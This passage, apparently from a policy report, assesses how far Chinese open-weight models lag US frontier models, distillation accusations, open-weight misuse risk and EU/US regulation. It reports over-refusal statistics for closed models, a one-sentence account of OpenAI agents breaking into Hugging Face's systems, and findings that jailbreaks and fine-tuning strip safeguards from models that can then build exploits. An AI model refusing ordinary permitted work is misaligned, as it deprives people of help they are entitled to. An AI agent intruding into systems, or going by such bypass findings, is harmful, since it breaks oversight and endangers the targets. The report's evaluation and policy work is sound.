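Distillation lets a follower learn from a leader's model without breaking into the leader's systems. The follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Answers that include written-out reasoning are more useful, because the follower's model can learn the steps as well as the result. Developers routinely use distillation to make small versions of their own large models, but using it on a competitor's model against that competitor's terms is disputed.

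In February 2026, OpenAI told the US House of Representatives' committee on China that people linked to DeepSeek had been reaching OpenAI's models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Later that month, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Tom's Hardware, many people in the industry believe that distillation explains much of the recent progress of Chinese models, but several leading Chinese developers deny this.

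The accusations rest on the American companies' own records, which outsiders can't easily check. Both companies also have a commercial interest in persuading Washington that their rivals' progress is copied. Even if every account was fraudulent, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the followers' models. Measuring that would require comparing a model trained with the collected answers to the same model trained without them, which only the followers could do.

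The indirect evidence is ambiguous. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, did much worse at hacking than at ordinary programming, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible because the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a company copying their answers would collect few good examples. But a company with less compute might also have focused on what customers pay for. Zhipu's account of GLM-5.3 doesn't settle the matter either, because post-training can draw on a rival's answers or on the developer's own practice tasks.

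Events since October offer a partial test of the American account. Anthropic has described stronger defences against distillation, and leading developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with. A slowdown in Chinese progress would fit that account, but it would fit a chip shortage equally well, because access to rented chips shrank at about the same time.

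### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a follower's best model and finding when a leader was at the same level. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Epoch had earlier used the same index to find an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

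The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compares Chinese models with American ones. Its method comes from school testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i and each task *j* a difficulty δ_j, and the model's chance of success is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty are the same. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then plots ability against release date. On this scale, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as DeepSeek's model, had about 12 times its odds of solving a given task. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from six months before it, and similar in hacking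 to Claude Opus 4.6, from four months before.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only hacking ability. Testers gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and had them attack simulated company networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

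| Measured by | Followers | Method | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, 2023 to 2025 | General index, average of daily lags | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Same | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public and private tests in five fields | May 2026 | About 8 months |
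| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Closest American model by overall ability | July 2026 | About 6 months, from the release dates |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Followers look better on tests that they can see in advance. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models from two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included two whose questions are not public. V4 Pro solved 96% or 97% of the problems in three mathematics competitions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. On the two non-public tests, it scored 44% to Claude's 60% at rewriting software in another programming language, and 46% to Claude's 63% on abstract puzzles.

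The same pattern appears across 17 benchmarks with results up to the spring of 2026. The best open-weight models were about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Hosting problems may also account for part of the difference. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured server can make a model look worse than it is. To rule this out for V4 Pro, CAISI ran the model itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

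The size of the gap also depends heavily on which skill is tested. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the evaluation company Arena's test of designing web pages and other things users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models, tested without their usual safeguards, gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

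Even on a single test, a gap in scores can look quite different from a gap in time. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch put the average lag over the same period at only four months, partly because of its lenient rule for ties and partly because of how it counts time. If a leader reaches some level in August, nobody does better until November, and an open-weight model matches that level in April, the follower is eight months behind the day a leader first reached it. Epoch would count five months, because it measures from the last day that level was the best in the world.

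Even for one model, GLM-5.2, estimates of the lag behind closed models range from about three months to almost seven. The shortest estimate, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), uses the Artificial Analysis index, on which GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60 on the index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

Nearly all these comparisons leave out models that leaders haven't released. A leader may use a model internally for months before offering it to anyone else, or may never offer it to the public. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower matches it in October, the lag is six months from release but nine from completion. The nine-month lag is the relevant one for a rule about what leaders build or use internally, and the six-month lag for a rule about what they may sell. Followers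 can also hold models back, though most of the Chinese developers publish theirs quickly.

These differences make it hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly from 2025 to 2026. Its hacking figure for October 2026 is at the top of AISI's range, but the two come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that the gap could grow to nine months if defences against distillation hold.

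All of these lags also describe gaps that a follower has already closed, so they don't show how long the present leaders will stay ahead. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that this result does not predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

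### What a lag leaves out

A follower's model may be able to do something once but not reliably. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. All three can break into a small, poorly defended company network, at least if it has no active defenders, but the difference in reliability would matter a lot to an attacker with only one chance.

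A lower price can make up for some of this. AISI estimates that, at list prices, a long attempt at such an attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can afford many more attempts with a cheap model. More attempts only help if the model can succeed at all, and V4 Pro did worse on the network attack than an American model that was seven months older and not at the frontier.

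A lag also does not measure how widely people use a model, which matters for harms that grow with use. ByteDance's chatbot, one of the most popular in China, has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many in a week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. They have less money and fewer chips, so they could match the leaders' best model and still run far fewer copies of it. The shortage limits a model's use less when they publish the weights, because other people can then supply the hardware.

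Qian thinks people in Washington overlook such distinctions. She writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still describe China as catching up or even winning, often because they confuse frontier capability with other kinds of success in AI. But a model several months behind can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

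## What changes when a capable model's weights are public

Zhipu had already published GLM-5.3's weights when Epoch AI reported that the model could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. The company could not stop anyone from repeating the experiment and would probably never learn if someone did. If the model had been closed, Zhipu could have watched for such requests and cut off the accounts that sent them.

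### Control before and after release

Developers of open-weight and closed models have different powers only after they release a model. Before then, both can test it, train it to refuse some requests, or decide to keep it to themselves.

| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can see requests and look for misuse | The publisher sees only what people send to its own service |
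| Refuse a customer | The developer can check identities and keep some uses for approved organizations | Anyone can download a copy |
| Withdraw access | The developer can close an account or shut the model down | Existing copies go on working |
| Fix a fault | One change reaches every user | The publisher can issue a new version, but users can keep the old one |

Closed models also have many faults. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the non-profit Far.ai tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, it discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred. Universal jailbreaks work on many kinds of forbidden request, but the companies can change their filters once they learn of one. With an open-weight model, anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards trained into it. Mistral, a French developer, has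 released a small model called Shieldstral that screens what goes into and comes out of other models. It helps a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but an attacker will leave it out.

Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need eleven chips, or six at half the numerical precision. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is almost four times as large, with 2.8 trillion weights according to The Wire China.

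Most users therefore go through a hosting company, which can monitor them and turn them away much as a closed developer can. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. She was answering worries about data flowing to China, but the point also applies to misuse. However, a customer refused by one host can try another, and a determined group with a modest budget can rent chips and run the model itself, though a teenager acting on a whim probably can't.

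### Copies and derivatives

In March 2026, Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, with some funding from a government programme. People who looked at its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The article also says that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, and another government-funded Japanese model are built on Alibaba's Qwen.

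If the law had required DeepSeek to monitor V3 for misuse and repair dangerous faults, DeepSeek could have done so on its own service. But people using Rakuten's derivative of V3 need not send anything to DeepSeek, and a repaired V3 would not affect them until Rakuten adopted it. DeepSeek might not even know the derivative existed.

The duties don't pass automatically to Rakuten either. To become a frontier developer under California's law, it would have to use about 30 times V3's estimated training compute on its own changes. The EU's threshold is lower. It treats a modified model as new if the changes use about a third of the original training compute, which is roughly 1.1 × 10^24 operations for V3. A company can adapt a model to Japanese with much less compute than that. Nothing suggests that Rakuten's model is dangerous, and Rakuten is a large company that its own government can regulate,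 but someone who modifies a model for criminal purposes would be much harder to find.

A derivative can also be more capable than the original. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes OpenAegis, which its developers made by training Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 further on security work. They tested both models on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, with an hour for each task. Qwen 3.5 solved 29.6% of the tasks and OpenAegis solved 58.1%, well above GLM-5.2's 43.3%. Alibaba could therefore have tested Qwen 3.5 thoroughly before release, found only mediocre hacking ability, and seen no reason to withhold it.

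### Do open weights make closed models' safeguards pointless?

A person whom Claude refuses can turn to an open-weight model such as GLM instead. That makes Claude's refusals useless only if the model has the dangerous skill, the person can run it or find a willing host, and the model offers them something they couldn't already get from other sources.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a test of "marginal risk", which is how much an open model adds to the risk from closed models and older tools such as search engines. An assessor first describes a particular threat, then works out how large the risk would be without the open model and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then estimates what the model adds and how easily defenders could adapt, stating any assumptions. Kapoor and his co-authors applied this test to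 published research and found the evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons too thin to say what open models added.

The same comparison applies to a closed model's safeguards. A refusal is useful only to the extent that the model would have helped the person more than whatever they can get elsewhere.

Open and closed models differ in what they refuse. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open model, against the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed models in skill and refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The tests are therefore good evidence about refusals, but they don't fully compare GLM-5.2's hacking skill with Opus 4.7's.

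CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of ten longer tasks that required building an attack on a known flaw but didn't mention a malicious purpose, so an attacker would only need to leave out the reason for asking. SaferAI's result makes sense if its tasks were more like the second kind. CAISI says its figures are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact.

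A model that complies with hacking requests is less dangerous if it isn't good at hacking. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never gained full control of the program, which the best American models often did when tested without their usual safeguards. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

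These were preliminary results from a small set of tests. Irregular, a security-testing company, reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long tasks, but K3 had no verified successes on FrontierCyber, Irregular's harder test set. In July, then, someone who wanted a working attack on a browser could not get the same help from an open model as from an American model without safeguards, so the safeguards on American models were still withholding help that open models could not provide.

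GLM-5.3 weakened that argument within weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that the model can build complete attacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had first seen in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has reasons to stress the danger, since it sells a competing product and wants rules for open models. But Epoch AI has no such product, and its Firefox result points the same way.

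An attacker who needs only GLM-5.3's level of skill therefore gains little by jailbreaking Claude, so a leader's safeguards are pointless for a growing set of older skills. They still matter for newer skills beyond that level, and Epoch's index puts the best closed models six to seven months ahead in hacking.

Biological risk is harder to judge. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much the model would help someone who wanted to make a weapon. That person would also still need a laboratory.

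The comparison also suggests that some closed models now refuse too much. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 steps of security work. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to write an attack or a proof of concept (a small program that shows a flaw is real), including 157 of the less risky kind. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the less risky proofs of concept and 76% of the riskier ones. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.3 refused nothing, DeepSeek's model refused five times and Xiaomi's ten. When an open model can already do a low-risk task well, a closed developer that refuses it protects almost nobody and hinders people who fix software.

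### What users gain from open weights

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to analyse material from the attack while it was under way, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. One company's experience doesn't show whether public weights help attackers or defenders more overall. But even Hugging Face, which is better staffed than a hospital, had trouble getting help from closed models during the attack.

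Users of closed models can also lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with them. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounts that in June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. No government or company can similarly cut off access to a copy of GLM-5.2 that a business already runs. But the business still relies on Zhipu to publish better models, and a publisher can decide to keep later models closed, as Alibaba did with its large Qwen 4.

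Open models also put pressure on prices. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg and Gottumukkala, 2026) tested models on writing rules for detecting attacks, a purely defensive task. The small GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at $2 a run, Grok 4.6 scored 0.71 at $28, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. Under the benchmark's standard message limit, the leading models' scores were too close to separate, so the cheaper model's advantage appeared only when it was allowed more turns. Many hosts can offer the same open model, which makes it hard for any of them to charge much more than the cost of the chips.

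Evidence for wider economic benefits is thinner. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, mentions nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. It also cites an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. CFG concedes that there is little comprehensive evidence about advanced open-weight models. Ordinary open-source software is a poor guide to them in one respect, because people can read its code to see what it does, and nobody can yet do that with a model's weights.

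Published weights still allow a good deal of inspection. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without having to ask Zhipu for anything. Outsiders discovered the origin of Rakuten's model because they could open its files. With a closed model, they would have had to rely on the company's word or on clues in the model's answers. In *Open Technical Challenges for Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. They count open research and testing among the advantages of such models, but also point out that people can modify them however they like, use them without oversight, and spread them irreversibly.

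### What a publisher can do before release

A developer that releases a model's weights has to do most of its safety work before anyone downloads the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to test for misuse: automated tests, experts playing the attacker, and uplift trials, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model and another without it. An uplift trial measures marginal risk most directly, but it is slow and expensive.

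Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to account for how others might modify them. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added only a little to what other open models could do in biology. This test is more useful than checking how often the published version refuses requests, because it measures what a hostile user might be able to make from the model. However, OpenAI could test only the methods it knew in 2025. The improvement from Qwen 3.5 to OpenAegis shows how much a later team can add with the right training data.

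Publishers increasingly compare their models with ones that are already public. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open model, with 12 others, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and rates its effect on four kinds of severe risk as "Limited". If GLM-5.3 is already available, a new model that is worse at hacking adds little to the danger. But a publisher whose model is slightly better can make nearly the same argument. Ten successive releases that each increase a dangerous skill by 5% increase it by 63% in total, although each looks minor compared with the one before. A regulator could account for this cumulative increase by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of two years earlier.

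After testing, a publisher can release the model in stages. In August 2026, Zhipu said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security companies got access first, in controlled environments. The staged release was a real change for Zhipu, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's continuing requirement that organizations register to use their most capable hacking models.

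Two weeks is enough time to fix some of the flaws the model has already found, but most organizations take longer to install updates. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer release the model in stages. CFG proposes that developers open a model further only as risk assessments show that it is safe, so some models would never be fully opened. Zhipu, by contrast, announced the publication date along with the warning.

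Developers can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text that could help with biological weapons. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

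The filtered models knew far less about the removed subjects and did just as well on unrelated tests. The team then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few dozen. To undo this kind of safeguard, someone has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model, which is much harder than overcoming a refusal.

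*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when the researchers put it in the question, as a search tool might. GLM-5.2 has about a hundred times as many weights as these models and may be better at working out missing facts from general science. So filtering is most promising for knowledge that is rare, specialized and hard to find elsewhere.

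Hacking does not fit that description well. A model that understands code well enough to repair it also understands much of what an attacker needs, and no publisher wants to leave bugs out of a coding model's training data. Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 its skill partly by having it practise security tasks, which filtering the original text would not have prevented. Moonshot could leave out such practice, and its cut in hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro may make that model less useful to attackers. But OpenAegis shows that someone else can supply the practice later. Filtering hacking material probably makes misuse harder without preventing a model from gaining the skill.

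### European and American rules for open weights

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on providers of most open models. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that people must pay for or whose licences forbid commercial use from this exemption.

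The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers owe all four basic duties as well as the heavier ones for such models. GLM-5.2 is similar in size to GLM-5, so it could fall on either side of the EU's compute threshold. Which rules apply may depend on how much post-training Zhipu did.

Some of the heavier duties make little sense for a developer that publishes its model's weights. It can test the model before release as well as any other developer can, but it will learn of incidents only if someone reports them, and securing weights that anyone can download is pointless. The EU's rules therefore affect a published model mainly through what its developer does before release.

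By contrast, the United States' voluntary testing programme will reportedly not cover Chinese rivals' open-weight models. The programme stems from an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, under which companies could submit their most advanced models for government review. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, says officials told the leading American developers about the exclusion on August 4. The framework was still unpublished and might remain so. The story describes the decision as a setback for Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

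On paper, the decision fits the objection to leader-only rules almost exactly, because the government reviews companies that can monitor their users and leaves out models that nobody can recall. In practice, it may have changed less than it seems to, since the programme was voluntary and a Chinese company had little reason to hand an unreleased model to the American government. CAISI also went on testing Chinese models without being invited, and published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills on September 17. Zhipu had already released the weights by then, so the assessment could only serve as a warning about a model in circulation. The test of Kimi K3 took place while Moonshot still controlled every copy, but neither government had the power to make the company delay the release.

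## How firms, models and users move between jurisdictions

Moonshot is largely beyond the reach of the British and American governments because it works under Chinese law. Other companies might deliberately put themselves beyond a rule. Regulatory arbitrage is choosing where to locate, train, release or buy to come under lighter rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for firms that relocate. But a company can also stay where it is and train its models abroad, or keep a product out of a strict market, and customers can switch to a foreign supplier. These four moves differ greatly in cost, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

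### Moving a company or a training run

OpenAI has warned that even modest compliance requirements could push AI development into countries with little oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes such arguments. A leading developer that moved would have to bring its researchers and find enough power and chips in the new country. It would also gain little under present laws, which depend largely on where a company does business. The EU's AI Act covers models on the European market wherever their developers are, and New York's law covers models deployed in the state, so a developer that moved would still be covered unless it also gave up its customers in those places.

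The cost of complying is also small for a leader. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that making an AI system or model comply with the EU's AI Act can cost up to €400,000, or add as much as 17% to development costs. The first figure is less than half a percent of a $100 million training run, but it could matter to a start-up. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) describes "regulatory flight", in which organizations choose not to develop a technology in a strict region. Such decisions are hard to count because organizations don't usually announce products they decided not to build. A cap on training compute would cost a leader far more than paperwork does, so companies that stay under today's laws might still leave under a cap.

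Training abroad is easier than relocating, since a company can rent a data centre without moving its staff. Yew and her co-authors suggest that one reason to do so is to avoid EU copyright law. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with that law, but it is unclear whether the law covers training in other countries. If it doesn't, a developer could train on copyrighted works elsewhere and still sell the model in Europe. Training abroad doesn't avoid the Act's safety duties, because they apply once the model is on the European market.

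Courts may reject arguments about server location. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply because the relevant processing took place on remote servers. The court let the case go ahead because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

Yew and her co-authors found little documented avoidance of the AI Act in 2025, when most of its duties did not yet apply, and took many of their examples from other fields. The clearest case of AI training moving abroad is Chinese developers renting chips elsewhere in Asia. They were responding to American chip rules, not a safety law, but the case shows that training can move when staying at home is enough of a disadvantage.

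### How EU law reaches a developer abroad

*Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a national regulator can usually bind foreign developers only when they sell into its territory or operate there. The EU interprets this condition broadly. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer places a model on the EU market by offering it there through an app, a cloud service or a download. Uploading the weights to a public repository also counts, and the responsible "provider" is the developer that uploaded them, not the company that runs the repository.

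A developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. This gives the authorities someone within their jurisdiction, and Friedl (2025) points out that they can fine the representative as well as the developer. But the requirement doesn't apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

Suppose Zhipu has no office or assets in Europe and uploads a new open-weight model above the systemic-risk threshold. Under the EU AI Act, it must appoint a representative and meet the Act's heavier duties. Only Zhipu knows exactly how much compute it used, but if it fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

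The Commission could then fine Zhipu up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For Zhipu, €15 million would be more than a third of its 2024 revenue, but the fine would be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. The Commission can also have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, but a recall would not delete the copies on other people's machines.

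Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, including the use of its model in products meant for the EU, a company that builds the model into such a product becomes the provider. That company is much easier to fine than the developer, but it did not train the model and may not be able to test it properly. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home is not a provider.

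The Act also gives developers until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 both qualify for this later deadline.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office first used them on August 29, when it sent legally binding requests for information. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission also wrote to Chinese companies, though it did not name them. Their replies will be an early test of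 whether the Commission can enforce the Act against Chinese developers.

Even developers with large European businesses can be hard to supervise. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect, and the AI Office had struggled to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

### The Brussels effect

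A foreign developer that wants European customers may end up following European rules everywhere, an outcome known as the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) built on the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, which applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. In their account, a company first decides whether the EU market is worth the cost of complying. If it is, the company will sell the compliant version everywhere unless a second version, for countries with looser rules, would bring in more than it costs to build and maintain.

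The effect is stronger when the market is large, the regulator is strict and competent, and customers keep buying even if the product becomes more expensive or does less. It is also stronger when separate versions would have to diverge early in development, because the company would then maintain two sets of technology. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected the effect for parts of the Act, particularly among large American technology companies, and thought it might extend to general-purpose models.

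For those models, the cost of a second version varies greatly by duty. A developer that tests a model for hacking skill to satisfy the EU has tested the same weights it sells in India. Protecting the weights from theft protects them everywhere. But a developer can change a filter, a warning or the list of eligible customers from one country to the next at little cost.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, offers a partial test of the theory. Kroet (2025) reported on August 1, 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. Meta declined, even though signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including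 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The main holdouts, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, were still not on the list, although enforcement had begun.

Meta's refusal to sign is weaker evidence against the Brussels effect than it may seem, because Meta must still obey the Act if it offers models in the EU, and must show compliance in some other way. The signatures show that companies intend to comply in Europe, but that is only the first of the two choices in Siegmann and Anderljung's account, so they don't prove that the effect exists.

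Licence terms that exclude Europeans are stronger evidence against the theory. Meta's licences for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images as well as text (2024) and for Llama 4 (2025) gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. The Chinese company Tencent excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea in licences for its Hunyuan models. Such a clause costs a developer almost nothing to write and lets it offer the same weights to the rest of the world without making a European version.

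However, a clause of this kind may not remove the developer's duties. The Commission requires a developer that wants to avoid being the provider to also exclude products that other companies build on its models, but Meta's licences let Europeans use such products. Since anyone can copy a model file, the clause mostly deters companies that worry about being sued.

DeepSeek went further and denied that European law applied to it, as *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) recounts. On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not covered by the EU's data protection law. But Italians could still use the website, so on January 30 the authority prohibited DeepSeek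 from processing their data. The ban was still in force a year later. South Korea's regulator, which had a record of tough enforcement, got DeepSeek to comply and resume service within ten weeks.

Christakis and Raj conclude that the Brussels effect fails when a company regards Western markets as optional. DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% across parts of Africa, while its share in the West stayed low. This is good evidence that a company can grow very large without accepting European law, but little evidence that European regulation sent users to DeepSeek, because its largest shares are in places where American companies face other obstacles. China and Russia, for instance, had banned ChatGPT before Italy temporarily did so in 2023, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

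Competition could also weaken standards inside Europe. In *DeepSeek*, the American think tank CSIS reports that European officials told it DeepSeek's success might encourage other companies to neglect basic safeguards to release similar models quickly.

### What carbon leakage can and cannot teach

Climate economists have spent decades measuring how much of a rule's benefit disappears abroad. When a country taxes carbon, some of its factories lose business to foreign ones that pay no tax. The leakage rate is

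leakage rate = increase in emissions abroad / decrease in emissions at home

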